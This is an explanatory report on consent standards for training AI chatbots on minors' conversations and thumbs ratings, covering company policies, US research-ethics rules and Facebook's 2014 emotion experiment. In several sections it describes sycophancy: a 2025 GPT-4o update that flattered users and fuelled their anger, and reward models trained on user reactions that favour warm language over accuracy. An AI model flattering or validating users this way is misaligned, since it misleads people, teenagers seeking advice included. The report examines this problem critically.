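# Consent standards for training AI models on minors' conversations and feedback

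## How minors' chats become training data

AI companies improve their chatbots partly by using records of what users type, what the chatbot replies, and how users rate the replies. Some of those users are minors (under 18). Consent standards set out who has to agree before a company trains a model on a minor's conversations or feedback, what the agreement has to cover, and whether the minor can later withdraw it. These standards draw on research ethics and privacy law, whose main ideas long predate chatbots.

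Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot about a quarrel at home. The chatbot sides with the teenager and praises how maturely they handled it, and the teenager taps the thumbs-up. The service now holds the message, the reply, the rating and a log of when each event happened. Such records of use are called deployment data. They become training data if the company uses them to adjust a model's internal settings, but they also have several other uses. This example doesn't describe a particular product, and the account below draws on several companies because they document different parts of the process.

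### Where the conversation goes

When a teenager sends a message, the model computes a reply from that message and anything earlier in the chat. This step involves no training because it does not change the model's parameters. The service usually keeps the chat in the user's history, and some services also store "memories" that tailor later replies to the same person. Memories do this by changing the model's input, without changing the model itself.

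Chats can become training data when safety checks flag them for signs of danger or misuse. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models its safeguards team uses to detect violations, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* This basis for training is separate from the user's choice to allow it. A conversation about a quarrel that involved threats or talk of self-harm could plausibly be flagged.

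In human review, employees or contractors read, label or rate chats. For one study of how people use Claude, Anthropic had people read conversations that users had submitted, for example as feedback, to check an automated analysis of each conversation's topic and whether Claude had pushed back. For a teenager who has written about their family, this is probably the most personal use of a chat, since a stranger reads it.

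Stored conversations can also be used to test later models. Anthropic takes real chats about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles that people shared through its feedback button, and has a new model continue them partway through, as though it had written the earlier replies. The older models had sometimes answered badly, and the test measures whether the new one can change course. Anthropic ran the same kind of test on Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, using requests for personal guidance that earlier models had met with sycophancy (unearned flattery or agreement). A chat in which a user gave a thumbs-up to a flattering answer about a family quarrel would suit this test. Using the chat this way helps detect flattery, which is a reason to judge testing separately from training.

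According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company also tests promising new versions of ChatGPT on a small number of users before release, looking at their thumbs ratings, their choices between side-by-side replies, and their patterns of use. A teenager's thumbs rating can therefore count towards the decision to release a model even if nobody trains on that rating.

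Developers can also train on the text itself. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found from companies' privacy policies that six large US developers appear to do so by default. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its datasets before training, but some may remain, and a detailed story about a family can identify that family without naming anyone.

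Rating a reply can also turn a chat into training data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that when a user rates a reply, the entire conversation may be used for training, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID before using it, and may train on it. A teenager who means to rate only one reply about a quarrel can therefore submit the full account of it.

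### Learning from text and learning from a rating

Training on text teaches a model to imitate it. The model predicts each next word in a passage, and training adjusts its settings to make the actual next word more likely. Developers first do this with enormous amounts of text to make a base model, then with a smaller set of examples of good replies written by people or existing models. If a teenager's chat is included at either stage, the model can learn content from it, such as a turn of phrase, the way teenagers describe their parents or, in a bad case, a private detail that it later reproduces.

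A thumbs-up records only that a user liked a particular reply at that point in a conversation. Ratings like this, and records of which of two replies someone preferred, are preference data, which developers use to teach a model what to aim for. In the procedure OpenAI describes, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores come from several "reward signals", including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

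Users can't rate every practice reply that such training produces, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. It learns from conversations paired with people's reactions to the replies. It can then score replies that no human has seen, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. The teenager's thumbs-up therefore very slightly raises the score of every reply that resembles the flattering one, even in conversations that have nothing to do with the quarrel. The people who receive those replies include adults and children who never rated anything.

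A reward model trained on user feedback can learn something quite different from what its developers want. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an example from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, which lets users react to a message with "love". The researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations, a tenth of which had such a reaction. The loved messages they read included encouragement, happy endings to conversations, and factual answers that seemed correct. But the reward model gave high scores to emotional, empathetic language and often to farewells, and it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. One high-scoring reply told the user to keep shining, offered to listen at any time, and said that they were loved. A teenager who had just had a quarrel might well love that message,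 whether or not it helped with the quarrel.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, with several changes at once, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had likely made the shift worse because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, and because the update combined several changes, nobody can tell how much the ratings contributed. Still, the users who tried the model before release had liked it, which fits OpenAI's explanation.

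Developers can also get such scores without user ratings. To train Claude on relationship advice, Anthropic wrote synthetic scenarios, had Claude produce two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles for the model's behaviour. This suggests that a developer can train a model to handle family quarrels well without asking 15-year-olds to rate its responses.

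### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

Most teenagers in the United States use chatbots. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025, found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. Only about half of the parents said that their teenager used chatbots. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026), a survey of 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, found that 67% used them, with use rising from 58% at ages 9 to 12 to 77% at 16 and 17.

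Many children use chatbots before they turn 13, the official minimum age on the most popular ones. In October 2026, the same nonprofit reported a separate survey of 1,211 US children aged 9 to 17 in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). The survey found that 36% of 9-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used one. Just under half of 9- to 12-year-olds had done so, a lower share than in the spring survey, but the two surveys used different samples and questions.

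The highest recent figure comes from the Jed Foundation, a US mental health charity, which found that 90% of some 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The students came from 21 schools and school districts already enrolled with the charity, according to The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the figure is less representative of the country as a whole. In the United Kingdom, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) gives 56% for children aged 8 to 17, counting AI of any kind.

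Much of this is homework and looking things up. In the Pew survey, 57% of teenagers had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun, compared with 12% for emotional support or advice. Other surveys find more personal use, depending on the question. Common Sense Media found that 37% of children who used any sort of AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and 39% of those aged 13 to 15 had. Ofcom found that 11% of British children had used AI as someone to talk to or as a friend. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he was afraid of a chemistry test and repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

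Many young people who ask chatbots for emotional advice tell nobody about it. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, an average raised by the 18- to 21-year-olds, at 24.1%. Of those who had asked, 63.3% had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult. Nearly all (91.7%) found the advice at least somewhat helpful. McBain and colleagues caution that this may reflect the chatbots' flattery more than the quality of the advice, a doubt that also applies to thumbs-up ratings.

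In the spring survey by Common Sense Media, 71% of children correctly marked as true that chatbots might use what you tell them to train or improve the AI, but only 24% were sure. The question did not cover ratings, so a teenager could answer it correctly without knowing what the thumbs-up does.

### Consent, permission and assent

Before McBain and colleagues could ask a 15-year-old six questions about chatbots, a review board had to approve the study, an adult in the household had to agree in writing, and the teenager had to agree too. Research ethics uses separate terms for these agreements, and reserves "consent" for the agreement a competent person gives on their own behalf. The US rules for research on children, set out in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017), define permission as a parent or guardian's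 agreement to the child taking part, and assent as the child's own affirmative agreement. Failing to object does not count as assent. The rules define a child as anyone below the legal age of consent to the procedures involved, under the law of the place where the research happens, so the cutoff is not always 18.

The distinction between a parent's permission and a child's assent dates to the 1970s. In 1974, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, Congress set up a national commission on research ethics. The commission's 1979 Belmont Report based informed consent on "respect for persons", a principle that requires letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot fully do so. An adult's consent ordinarily meets both requirements. But a parent's signature can protect a child while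 ignoring what the child wants, and a child's yes expresses a wish without showing that the child has understood the risks. In a 1977 report on research with children, the commission had therefore reserved "consent" for what people decide on their own behalf, and used "permission" for a parent's agreement and "assent" for a child's. The Department of Health and Human Services wrote both permission and assent into its regulations on 8 March 1983.

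Those rules for children are now subpart D of the federal regulation on human subjects, 45 CFR 46. Subpart A is called the Common Rule because more than a dozen other federal departments and agencies adopted the same text in 1991. It requires an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that examines the risks to participants and the arrangements for consent, to approve a study before it begins, unless the study is exempt.

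By these definitions, the 15-year-old has agreed to very little. If the service trains on chats unless users object, the teenager's silence is only a failure to object, which does not count as assent. The thumbs-up is an affirmative act, but it expresses approval only of the reply. No one asked the teenager about taking part in model training or consulted a parent.

### The decisions that follow

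Whether that matters depends on what companies now do with a chat like this one, and whether they treat it differently when the account belongs to a teenager. It also depends on whether training a model on the chat is research, or enough like research that the same protections should apply. Finally, it depends on what the law allows a company to do with the words of a 15-year-old, who in the United States is too old for the federal rule on parental consent online and too young to count as an adult.

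None of this helps unless the company knows that the user is 15, and finding out may require collecting more data. If it does know, it has to decide whose agreement it needs, and asking a parent is awkward when the conversation is about a quarrel with that parent. Months later, someone may want to use the stored chat for a purpose nobody mentioned at the time, or have a contractor read it. The thumbs-up needs a separate decision because it can influence how a model treats millions of other people. The teenager may also change their mind or turn 18 after training ends.

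## What AI companies do with minors' chats now

AI companies have different rules for training on teenagers' chats. Microsoft has promised not to train its Copilot chatbot on signed-in users under 18. Google trains on the chats in a teenager's personal account only if the teenager turns on a setting. When a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI allows training by default, but the parent can turn it off. The companies often revise the privacy policies and help pages where they publish these rules, so readers need a rule's date to judge whether it still applies.

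### Six developers' policies in 2025

King and colleagues at Stanford University made the widest comparison, which covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety and security, and by some estimates they held nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers collected 28 documents, including each company's main privacy policy, the narrower policies and help pages linked from it, and the policies shown to users when they open an account. They labelled passages by hand according to the practice described, using categories drawn mostly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's labels. Nearly all the documents date from May 2025. The study does not cover xAI, Snapchat or Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters.

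All six companies appear to train on chats by default, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed the training and explained how to opt out. Anthropic had trained only on the chats of users who opted in, but in August 2025 it announced a switch to opt-out, and the researchers updated its entry before publication. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot, Nova, that the company might keep and review users' conversations to improve its services, "including AI models". The companies generally left business customers' chats out of training unless those customers opted in.

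King and colleagues report that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if the teenagers opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI gave no rule for minors' chats, but all three accepted users from the age of 13, so the researchers inferred that they probably trained on teenagers' chats just as they did on adults'. The other two companies were Anthropic, which accepted no users under 18 but did not verify ages at sign-up, and Microsoft, which stated that it did not train Copilot on signed-in users under 18.

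It is unclear whether Amazon allows teenagers to have accounts, which is the first step of that inference. In the paper's text, Amazon lets people aged 13 and over open accounts, but the comparison table lists Amazon as not allowing accounts for 13- to 18-year-olds. If the table is right, the count falls to three. Either way, Google, which asked teenagers first, was the only one of the four to state in writing that it trained on their chats.

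The other three companies' silence is some evidence that they don't leave teenagers out. A company that trains on everyone's chats by default has to do extra work to exclude teenagers, and it would have good reason to advertise that it had, as Microsoft did. Meta's position was perhaps the least favourable to teenagers, because King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out. It also trained on the posts, photos and captions that people shared on its other products, but not on their private messages.

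### The parent's switch at OpenAI

OpenAI has since published a default for some teenagers, which supports the researchers' inference. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically gives a version of ChatGPT with added protections to anyone who states an age between 13 and 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* also describes optional parental controls, which let a parent manage certain settings for a teenager after the two link their accounts.

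One of those settings, "Improve the model for everyone", allows OpenAI to use the teenager's conversations to improve its models. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, in a copy from late November 2026, lists it as on by default. *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, apparently an earlier version of the same help page, lists it as off by default in a copy from about August 2026.

The change seems to have come in late summer. The older page does not use the name ChatGPT for Teens, which suggests OpenAI wrote it before the launch on 18 August. By about September, Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* listed the setting as on. OpenAI may have changed the default at the launch or soon after, or it may have corrected a mistake in the older page. The newer page does not explain the difference, or what happened to families who linked their accounts while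 the page listed the setting as off and who may never have looked at it again.

While the accounts are linked, the teenager can see whether the setting is on but can't change it. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so. In the 15-year-old's case, the parent in the quarrel may decide whether OpenAI can train on the teenager's description of it. That parent can't read the conversation, because linking gives no access to chats. Turning the setting off the next day might not keep the conversation out of training, because OpenAI warns that a change may apply only to new conversations.

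Many teenagers will not have an account linked to a parent's, and OpenAI's list of defaults covers only linked accounts. King and colleagues recorded that training was on by default for personal accounts and that users could turn it off. The same rule probably applies to unlinked teenagers, which would give a 15-year-old without parental controls more say over training than one with them. This does not settle whether either arrangement counts as a parent's permission or a child's assent.

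In other areas, OpenAI sets more protective defaults for teenagers than for adults. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, it shows no ads to teenagers on any plan, though adults on the free and cheapest paid plans may see them. Linking accounts also turns on an extra filter for sensitive content. OpenAI can already apply different rules to accounts it believes belong to minors, so leaving training on for linked accounts is a choice.

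King and colleagues also object to the setting's name, "Improve the model for everyone," arguing that it presents a company's interest as a public good and makes people feel guilty for refusing. They don't test whether the wording has that effect. Their more general point, that most people leave defaults alone, is better supported, and it probably applies even more to a parent who opened the controls to set quiet hours or limit sensitive content.

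Even if a parent turns the setting off, some of the teenager's conversations may still be used for training, because OpenAI's general opt-out does not cover rated conversations. The parental controls page does not mention ratings. If the same exception applies to linked teenagers, a thumbs-up on the flattering reply could allow OpenAI to train on the conversation about the quarrel even after a parent had refused.

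### Google's three kinds of account

Google has different rules for teenagers' personal accounts, accounts that parents manage for younger children, and school accounts. Summaries of "Google's policy on minors" can therefore contradict each other even if each is accurate about one type of account.

In a personal account, the main control is a setting called Keep Activity, which saves chats to the account and allows Google to train its AI models on them. Google told users in July 2026 that Keep Activity is on by default for those aged 18 or over. In its March 2025 privacy notice, Google (2025) also wrote, "Users under 18 can choose to turn it on." The 2026 help page gives the default only for adults, which implies that the setting is still off by default for teenagers.

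A teenager might turn on Keep Activity for reasons unrelated to training, because without it Gemini can't work with Google Docs, Google Drive, Maps, YouTube or Spotify, among others. Where Google offers these connections to teenagers, someone who wants Gemini to find a file for a school project must also accept training on their chats. Google already asks for permission to train on voice recordings in a separate box, unticked by default, so it can separate such choices.

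Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the questions and answers published with it, Google does not train on new chats while Keep Activity is off, unless the user sends feedback, an exception OpenAI also makes. Google then collects the feedback, the last 24 hours of the user's chats, and any files or other content in them, and it may use all of this to develop its machine-learning technologies. If the 15-year-old rated a single reply in the conversation about the quarrel, Google could also collect the teenager's other conversations from the same day. This assumes that a thumbs-up counts as feedback in personal accounts, as it does in Google's description of feedback from school and work accounts.

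Google also states that a user's Gemini settings do not control whether it turns chats into anonymised data for improving its services. Google may therefore still use a chat when the setting is "off", though it does not specify in the notice whether those improvements include training.

Children under 13, or under the equivalent age in their country, can use Gemini on a personal account only if a parent enables it through Family Link, Google's parental supervision app. Google tells parents that Keep Activity is "not available" to these children. If that means the setting is permanently off, Google's general rule would keep their chats out of training. But in the same guidance, Google invites children to mark replies as bad, without explaining whether it then trains on the report or the surrounding chats.

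Google's *Family Link Disclosure for Parents of Children under 13*, the notice parents receive about the account itself, never mentions model training. Under the disclosure, Google collects data that includes a child's queries to Gemini, and may use that data to improve its services and develop new ones. Either use could include training. Google also advises parents to warn children against sharing family information with Gemini or using it to discuss personal problems, so it evidently expects that some children will do these things.

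School accounts have the strictest rule. When Google opened the Gemini app to school users of all ages, it stated that nobody would review their data or use it to train AI models (*The Gemini app is now available to all education users*, 2025). Google repeats this for every edition of its education software in its answers to schools. The wording for business, education and public-sector customers in Google (2026) is slightly weaker, since it rules out training "without permission". That permission comes from the customer, so a school could presumably give it without asking the student or a parent.

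Google uses thumbs ratings from school accounts to track satisfaction and fix bugs, but not to train the generative models behind its school and workplace tools. A thumbs-up from a personal account could submit a day's chats, but one from a school account would not submit them to train those models.

Students do not necessarily choose to have Gemini on their school accounts. Torney's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* describes how Google switched on a Gemini feature in its Classroom software by default for many school students in August 2026. The change affected schools that had already given students access to Gemini or a related tool, and several administrators learned of it only afterwards. The promise about training did not change, but the episode shows that strict limits on training can coexist with very loose consent to using the chatbot at all.

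If the 15-year-old typed the same message about the quarrel into the chatbot at home and at school, Google would therefore treat the two differently. The school's contract protects both the text and the rating by default, whereas the teenager's own account protects only the text.

### The rules side by side

The table below collects these rules. The entries for Google and OpenAI come mainly from the companies' own pages, and the others mainly from the study by King and colleagues. The older entries may be out of date, since several companies revised their policies during the study.

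| Service and date | Minimum age | Are minors' chats used for training? | Default | Who can change it | Are ratings treated differently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, teenager linked to a parent (November 2026) | 13 | Yes, unless the parent turns it off | On | The parent, while the accounts are linked | Yes: under the general rule, a rating can submit the whole chat despite an opt-out |
| OpenAI, teenager with no linked parent | 13 | Probably; no separate rule found for this group | Probably on | Probably the teenager | Probably the same as above |
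| Google, account managed by a parent (2026) | None stated; a parent must enable access | Apparently not | Keep Activity unavailable | Nobody | Unclear: the child can report a bad reply |
| Google, teenager's own account (2025–26) | 13, or the local equivalent | Only if the teenager turns on Keep Activity | Off | The teenager | Yes: feedback can submit the last 24 hours of chats |
| Google, school account (2026) | None; open to all ages | No, unless the customer gives permission | Off | The school | Yes: not used to train the models behind these tools |
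| Microsoft Copilot (May 2025) | 13 | No, if the minor is signed in | Off | Not applicable | Not stated |
| Meta AI (May 2025) | 13 | Not stated; researchers inferred yes | Probably on | No clear opt-out | Not stated |
| Amazon Nova (May 2025) | 13 in the paper's text; its table shows no teenage accounts | Not stated; researchers inferred yes | Probably on | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic's Claude (September 2025) | 18 | Minors may not use it | On for adults | The adult user | Yes: a rating submits the whole chat, which Anthropic may train on |

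Anthropic's minimum age of 18 and Microsoft's promise both depend on how well the company can tell who is a minor. A 15-year-old who claims to be an adult on Claude would get the adult default, and Anthropic would treat the chat as available for training until it discovered the user's age. Microsoft's promise covers only signed-in users whom the company knows to be under 18.

### Whether a particular chat trained a model

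These documents all describe what a company allows itself to do, and it may do less. King and colleagues treat a statement that a company "may" train on chats as evidence that it does, unless the company explicitly rules the practice out. That is a sensible reading for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but the statement is weaker evidence of what happened to the data. A company could reserve the right to use teenagers' chats and then filter them out before training, perhaps because they contain too much personal information.

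A promise not to train is more informative, since any training on the data would break it. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that violates its own privacy notice. But someone would first have to detect the violation, and outsiders can't inspect the training data.

The policies also don't show which model a particular chat was used to train. King and colleagues found no details of how any of the six companies stored and processed chats before training, or of when they separated a chat from the user's identity. The conversation about the quarrel might have been used to train the next version of the chatbot, a later one, or none.

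Phrases such as "improve our models" also don't identify the kind of training. They could cover training on a conversation's text, training a reward model on its ratings, or building a filter that detects distress. The study found that only Anthropic's and Google's policies explicitly say the company trains on ratings, and it marked the other four companies as unspecified. OpenAI's current help pages do address training on ratings, which suggests how much the answer can depend on which documents a researcher collects and when.

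King and colleagues recommend that companies publish fuller records, including datasheets that describe what a training dataset contains. These records could show whether a company had included minors' chats and for what purpose. Showing how any one chat affected a model would be much harder, because isolating the effect of a single piece of training data is, as the researchers note, practically impossible.

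## Whether research rules should govern model training

The US rules that protect children in research rarely apply when a company trains a chatbot on its users' chats. Improving a product usually doesn't legally count as research, and even when it does, the rules usually don't bind a company that funds the work itself. Both reasons apply regardless of the users' age. The law therefore leaves open whether a company has a moral duty to handle a 15-year-old's chats as carefully as a university would have to.

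### What counts as research, and whom the rules bind

The Common Rule, whose current text appears in the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Such an investigation can include testing and evaluation. Training a model is systematic and involves a lot of testing, so the dispute is about whether it is designed to produce generalizable knowledge.

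*Need for Informed Consent in the Age of Ubiquitous Human Testing* (Kuhs, 2016) cites a definition of generalizable knowledge as theories, principles or relationships, or the data behind them, that scientific observation can corroborate. A trained model generalizes in the engineering sense, because it can handle conversations that were not in its training data, but its parameters are not a theory or a principle. The claim that teenagers' ratings make models more flattering would count as a theory or principle.

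The rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, if that agency has adopted the rule. A private chatbot developer with a federal grant to study teenagers' chats would therefore have to comply for that study. Many universities apply the rule to all their research on people, whoever funds it, according to Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014). But a university's commitment binds its own researchers and does not necessarily cover a company that works with them.

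State law might apply more broadly. The law professor James Grimmelmann has argued that a Maryland law extends the Common Rule to private companies. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users* calls that reading stretched and warns that it would put companies in many industries at legal risk for basic changes to their products. Even if Grimmelmann is right, the rule would cover a company's work only if that work met the definition of research.

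### Where improvement ends and research begins

The most useful official guidance on this question is HHS's advice on "quality improvement" in hospitals, which, like AI developers, change what they do and measure the results. The advice is not binding and predates the 2018 revision of the Common Rule, but HHS states that it still reflects the department's general thinking. It tells institutions to ask four questions in order. Is the activity research? Does it involve human subjects? Is it exempt? If not, does HHS conduct or support it, or has the institution given a written assurance that covers it?

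In one of the department's examples, a group of hospitals is not doing research when it adopts a procedure already known to reduce prescription errors and then checks its records to see whether errors have fallen. In another, a hospital introduces an untested treatment, partly to improve care and partly to gather scientific evidence of how well the treatment works. This may be research even though the hospital also wants to improve care.

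Plans to publish don't determine whether a project counts as research. People publish accounts of work that isn't research, and a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish it. An AI company therefore can't turn research into product development just by keeping the results private.

Routine training counts as product development under this distinction. Suppose a company filters a month of chats and trains its next model on them. The change resembles an untested treatment more than a proven procedure, because nobody knows exactly how the new model will behave. But the company is trying to improve its chatbot, not establish a scientific finding. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) makes the same point about Google, which once ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that would attract the most clicks on ads. As usually read, the Common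 Rule doesn't cover such work.

If the same company instead analysed thousands of teenagers' chats to learn whether chatbots take the teenager's side in family quarrels, and published the answer for other scientists, the work would be research. Whether it involved human subjects would depend on whether the researchers could readily identify the teenagers. Even if they could, a company paying for the study itself would not normally have to seek approval, whereas university researchers working with identifiable chats probably would.

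University researchers may also do more than a company would. *EduWild* (2026), by Liu, Xiao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed 900 conversations that intended users, mostly students, had with chatbots set up by teachers. A review board approved the study, and users gave informed consent before they started chatting, even though they had no accounts and the records contained no user identifiers. Users also had to confirm that they were at least 18, so the extra rules for children didn't apply and the findings don't cover children.

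The hardest case is a live comparison of two models on teenage users. Suppose a company randomly assigns half of these users to a chatbot that challenges them and half to one that agrees with them, then measures how often they come back. Under the Common Rule, manipulating a person's environment for research purposes is an intervention. So if this comparison is research, the teenagers are human subjects even if nobody learns their names.

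*Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, a comparison of trials in technology and medicine, points out that random assignment may not be enough to make a trial count as research. A company that only wants to choose which version to release is testing a product, but it is doing research if it wants to know whether agreeable chatbots make teenagers more dependent, even though it might use the same two models and the same users. Whether the trial legally counts as research would then depend on the company's intentions, which outsiders can hardly check. If the trial is privately funded, the rule usually wouldn't apply either way.

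A university researcher who wanted to study the 15-year-old's chat about the quarrel, with the teenager's name attached, would probably have to go to a review board first, but the company that holds the chat can train on it without consulting one.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

In 2014, an experiment on Facebook users set off a dispute over this gap. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the main list of posts from friends, to test whether emotions spread through text alone. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in the journal PNAS, in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University at the time of the experiment.

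The researchers ran two parallel experiments. One hid some posts by users' friends that contained positive words, and the other hid some that contained negative words. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user's ID, of being left out each time the user viewed the feed, but it stayed visible on the friend's own page. The control groups' feeds omitted a similar share of posts at random. Software counted the positive and negative words in what people wrote, so the researchers never read the posts.

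People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words than the control group, by about one word in a thousand, and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. Counting words is a crude measure of mood. In *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment* (2014), Robinson Meyer reports an objection from John Grohol, founder of a psychology website, that the software would give "I am not happy" points for positivity because it contains "happy". The effect on each person was tiny, but the researchers observed that at Facebook's scale even the smallest of these effects would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

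Nobody asked users for their consent to the experiment itself. Kramer and colleagues wrote that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which everyone accepts when they open an account, and that this acceptance constituted informed consent. The policy in force during the experiment did not mention research. According to *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* (Vincent, 2014), Facebook added the word four months later. Facebook replied that it had always asked permission to use people's information to provide and enhance its services, whether or not the policy used the word "research".

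AI companies rely on similar phrases about improving services and models. Facebook's reply shows how broadly a company can interpret them. A user who agrees to improvements might expect engineers to fix faults, but probably not to test whether they can change the user's mood.

No review board is known to have examined the experiment before it ran. Cornell's board decided it did not need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes and Cornell professor Jeffrey Hancock had worked only with the results. Cornell at first named the Army Research Office as a sponsor, then corrected this to say there was no external funding. The correction mattered because federal funding could have brought the experiment under the Common Rule.

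PNAS did not retract the paper, but in July 2014 it published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that PNAS requires adherence to the Common Rule, but that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow it when it collected the data. Verma was nevertheless concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with getting informed consent and letting users opt out.

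Facebook's experiment on users' emotions probably included minors. Facebook accepted users from the age of 13, and the researchers describe choosing nearly 700,000 people at random from those who viewed the site in English, without mentioning an age limit. Robert Klitzman and Paul Appelbaum concluded in The Hastings Center's *Facebook's Emotion Experiment* that the study "appears to have included children and adolescents" and that Facebook could easily have excluded them, since users state their age. Neither their essay nor the researchers' paper gives the number of minors.

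### The moral argument for protecting children's chats

*The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (Grimmelmann, 2015) argues that scientific experiments on users without consent or oversight raise serious ethical and legal concerns. One can make a similar argument about training on minors' chats. Research rules protect children because children can't fully judge, or effectively refuse, a use that mainly benefits other people, and training a model on their chats is such a use. The source of funding makes no difference to the child, so companies owe children comparable protection even without public money.

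The rules for children fit this account of their purpose because they limit risk as well as requiring a parent's permission and the child's assent. According to HHS, a review board can approve a study that carries more than minimal risk if the child stands to benefit directly and the benefit justifies the risk. Without a direct benefit, the board can approve only a minor increase over minimal risk, and only under further conditions. The point about refusal also applies to chatbots, since a teenager can't change the training setting while their OpenAI account is linked to a parent's.

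Many adults don't understand what they are agreeing to either. Kuhs describes data policies as take-it-or-leave-it contracts that most people never read. If that undermines adults' consent too, it is a reason to ask more of companies generally, but it doesn't make a 15-year-old's agreement better informed.

A company could answer that the risk to any one child is very small. The chat about the quarrel would be one among millions, the company may have removed names from it, and a model is very unlikely to repeat it to someone who knows the family. Rules that also govern drug trials might seem out of proportion to that risk.

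Research rules already make allowances for small risks. A single member of a review board can approve some minimal-risk studies, and a board can waive consent altogether. But a small risk isn't a sufficient reason not to ask. Even in the lowest risk category, the default is to get parental permission and the child's assent. To waive consent on the usual grounds, a board must also find that the waiver won't harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and that the study would be impracticable without a waiver. A company that already has a settings page for training would struggle to show that asking is impracticable.

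The definition of minimal risk could also be too lenient on companies. It compares a study's risks with those of daily life, and a company that trains on everyone's chats has made that practice part of its users' daily lives. If a company's own practices could set the baseline, any practice would become minimal-risk once it was common enough. Klitzman and Appelbaum considered a similar defence of the Facebook study and found it dubious. They acknowledged that Facebook adjusted people's feeds all the time, but said that trying to alter someone's mood went beyond what users would expect.

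Looking only at the risk to the child who wrote the chat is not enough, because training on a teenager's thumbs-up to flattery may harm other people who later receive flattering replies. The Common Rule does not count those people as human subjects of the training, because nobody is collecting information about them for it. A company could therefore follow the research rules and still overlook the main danger of training on that rating.

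Children benefit from better chatbots, so the claim that training mainly benefits others is also open to challenge. A model that has learned only from adults may misread a 15-year-old's slang, or give advice about a family quarrel that only suits someone who can move out. If companies exclude minors' chats from training, minors may get a worse service than adults. This serious disadvantage counts against a blanket ban on using their data.

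The benefit minors get from a better model doesn't count against asking for their agreement. Under research rules, only a direct benefit to the child who takes part can justify the higher level of risk, and a benefit to children in general cannot. A 15-year-old will get the improved model whether or not their own chat helped to train it. Children in general also benefit from medical research, and researchers still have to seek agreement before enrolling a child in a trial. How much weight the benefit deserves depends on whether other data would work equally well. Anthropic's use of synthetic scenarios to train Claude on relationship advice suggests that sometimes it would.

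A leak or a loss of trust hurts a teenager just as much when a company funds the work as when the government does. Federal funding explains why the government can attach conditions to a study, but PNAS and many universities already apply the Common Rule to research that the government doesn't fund.

### Tested and untested changes

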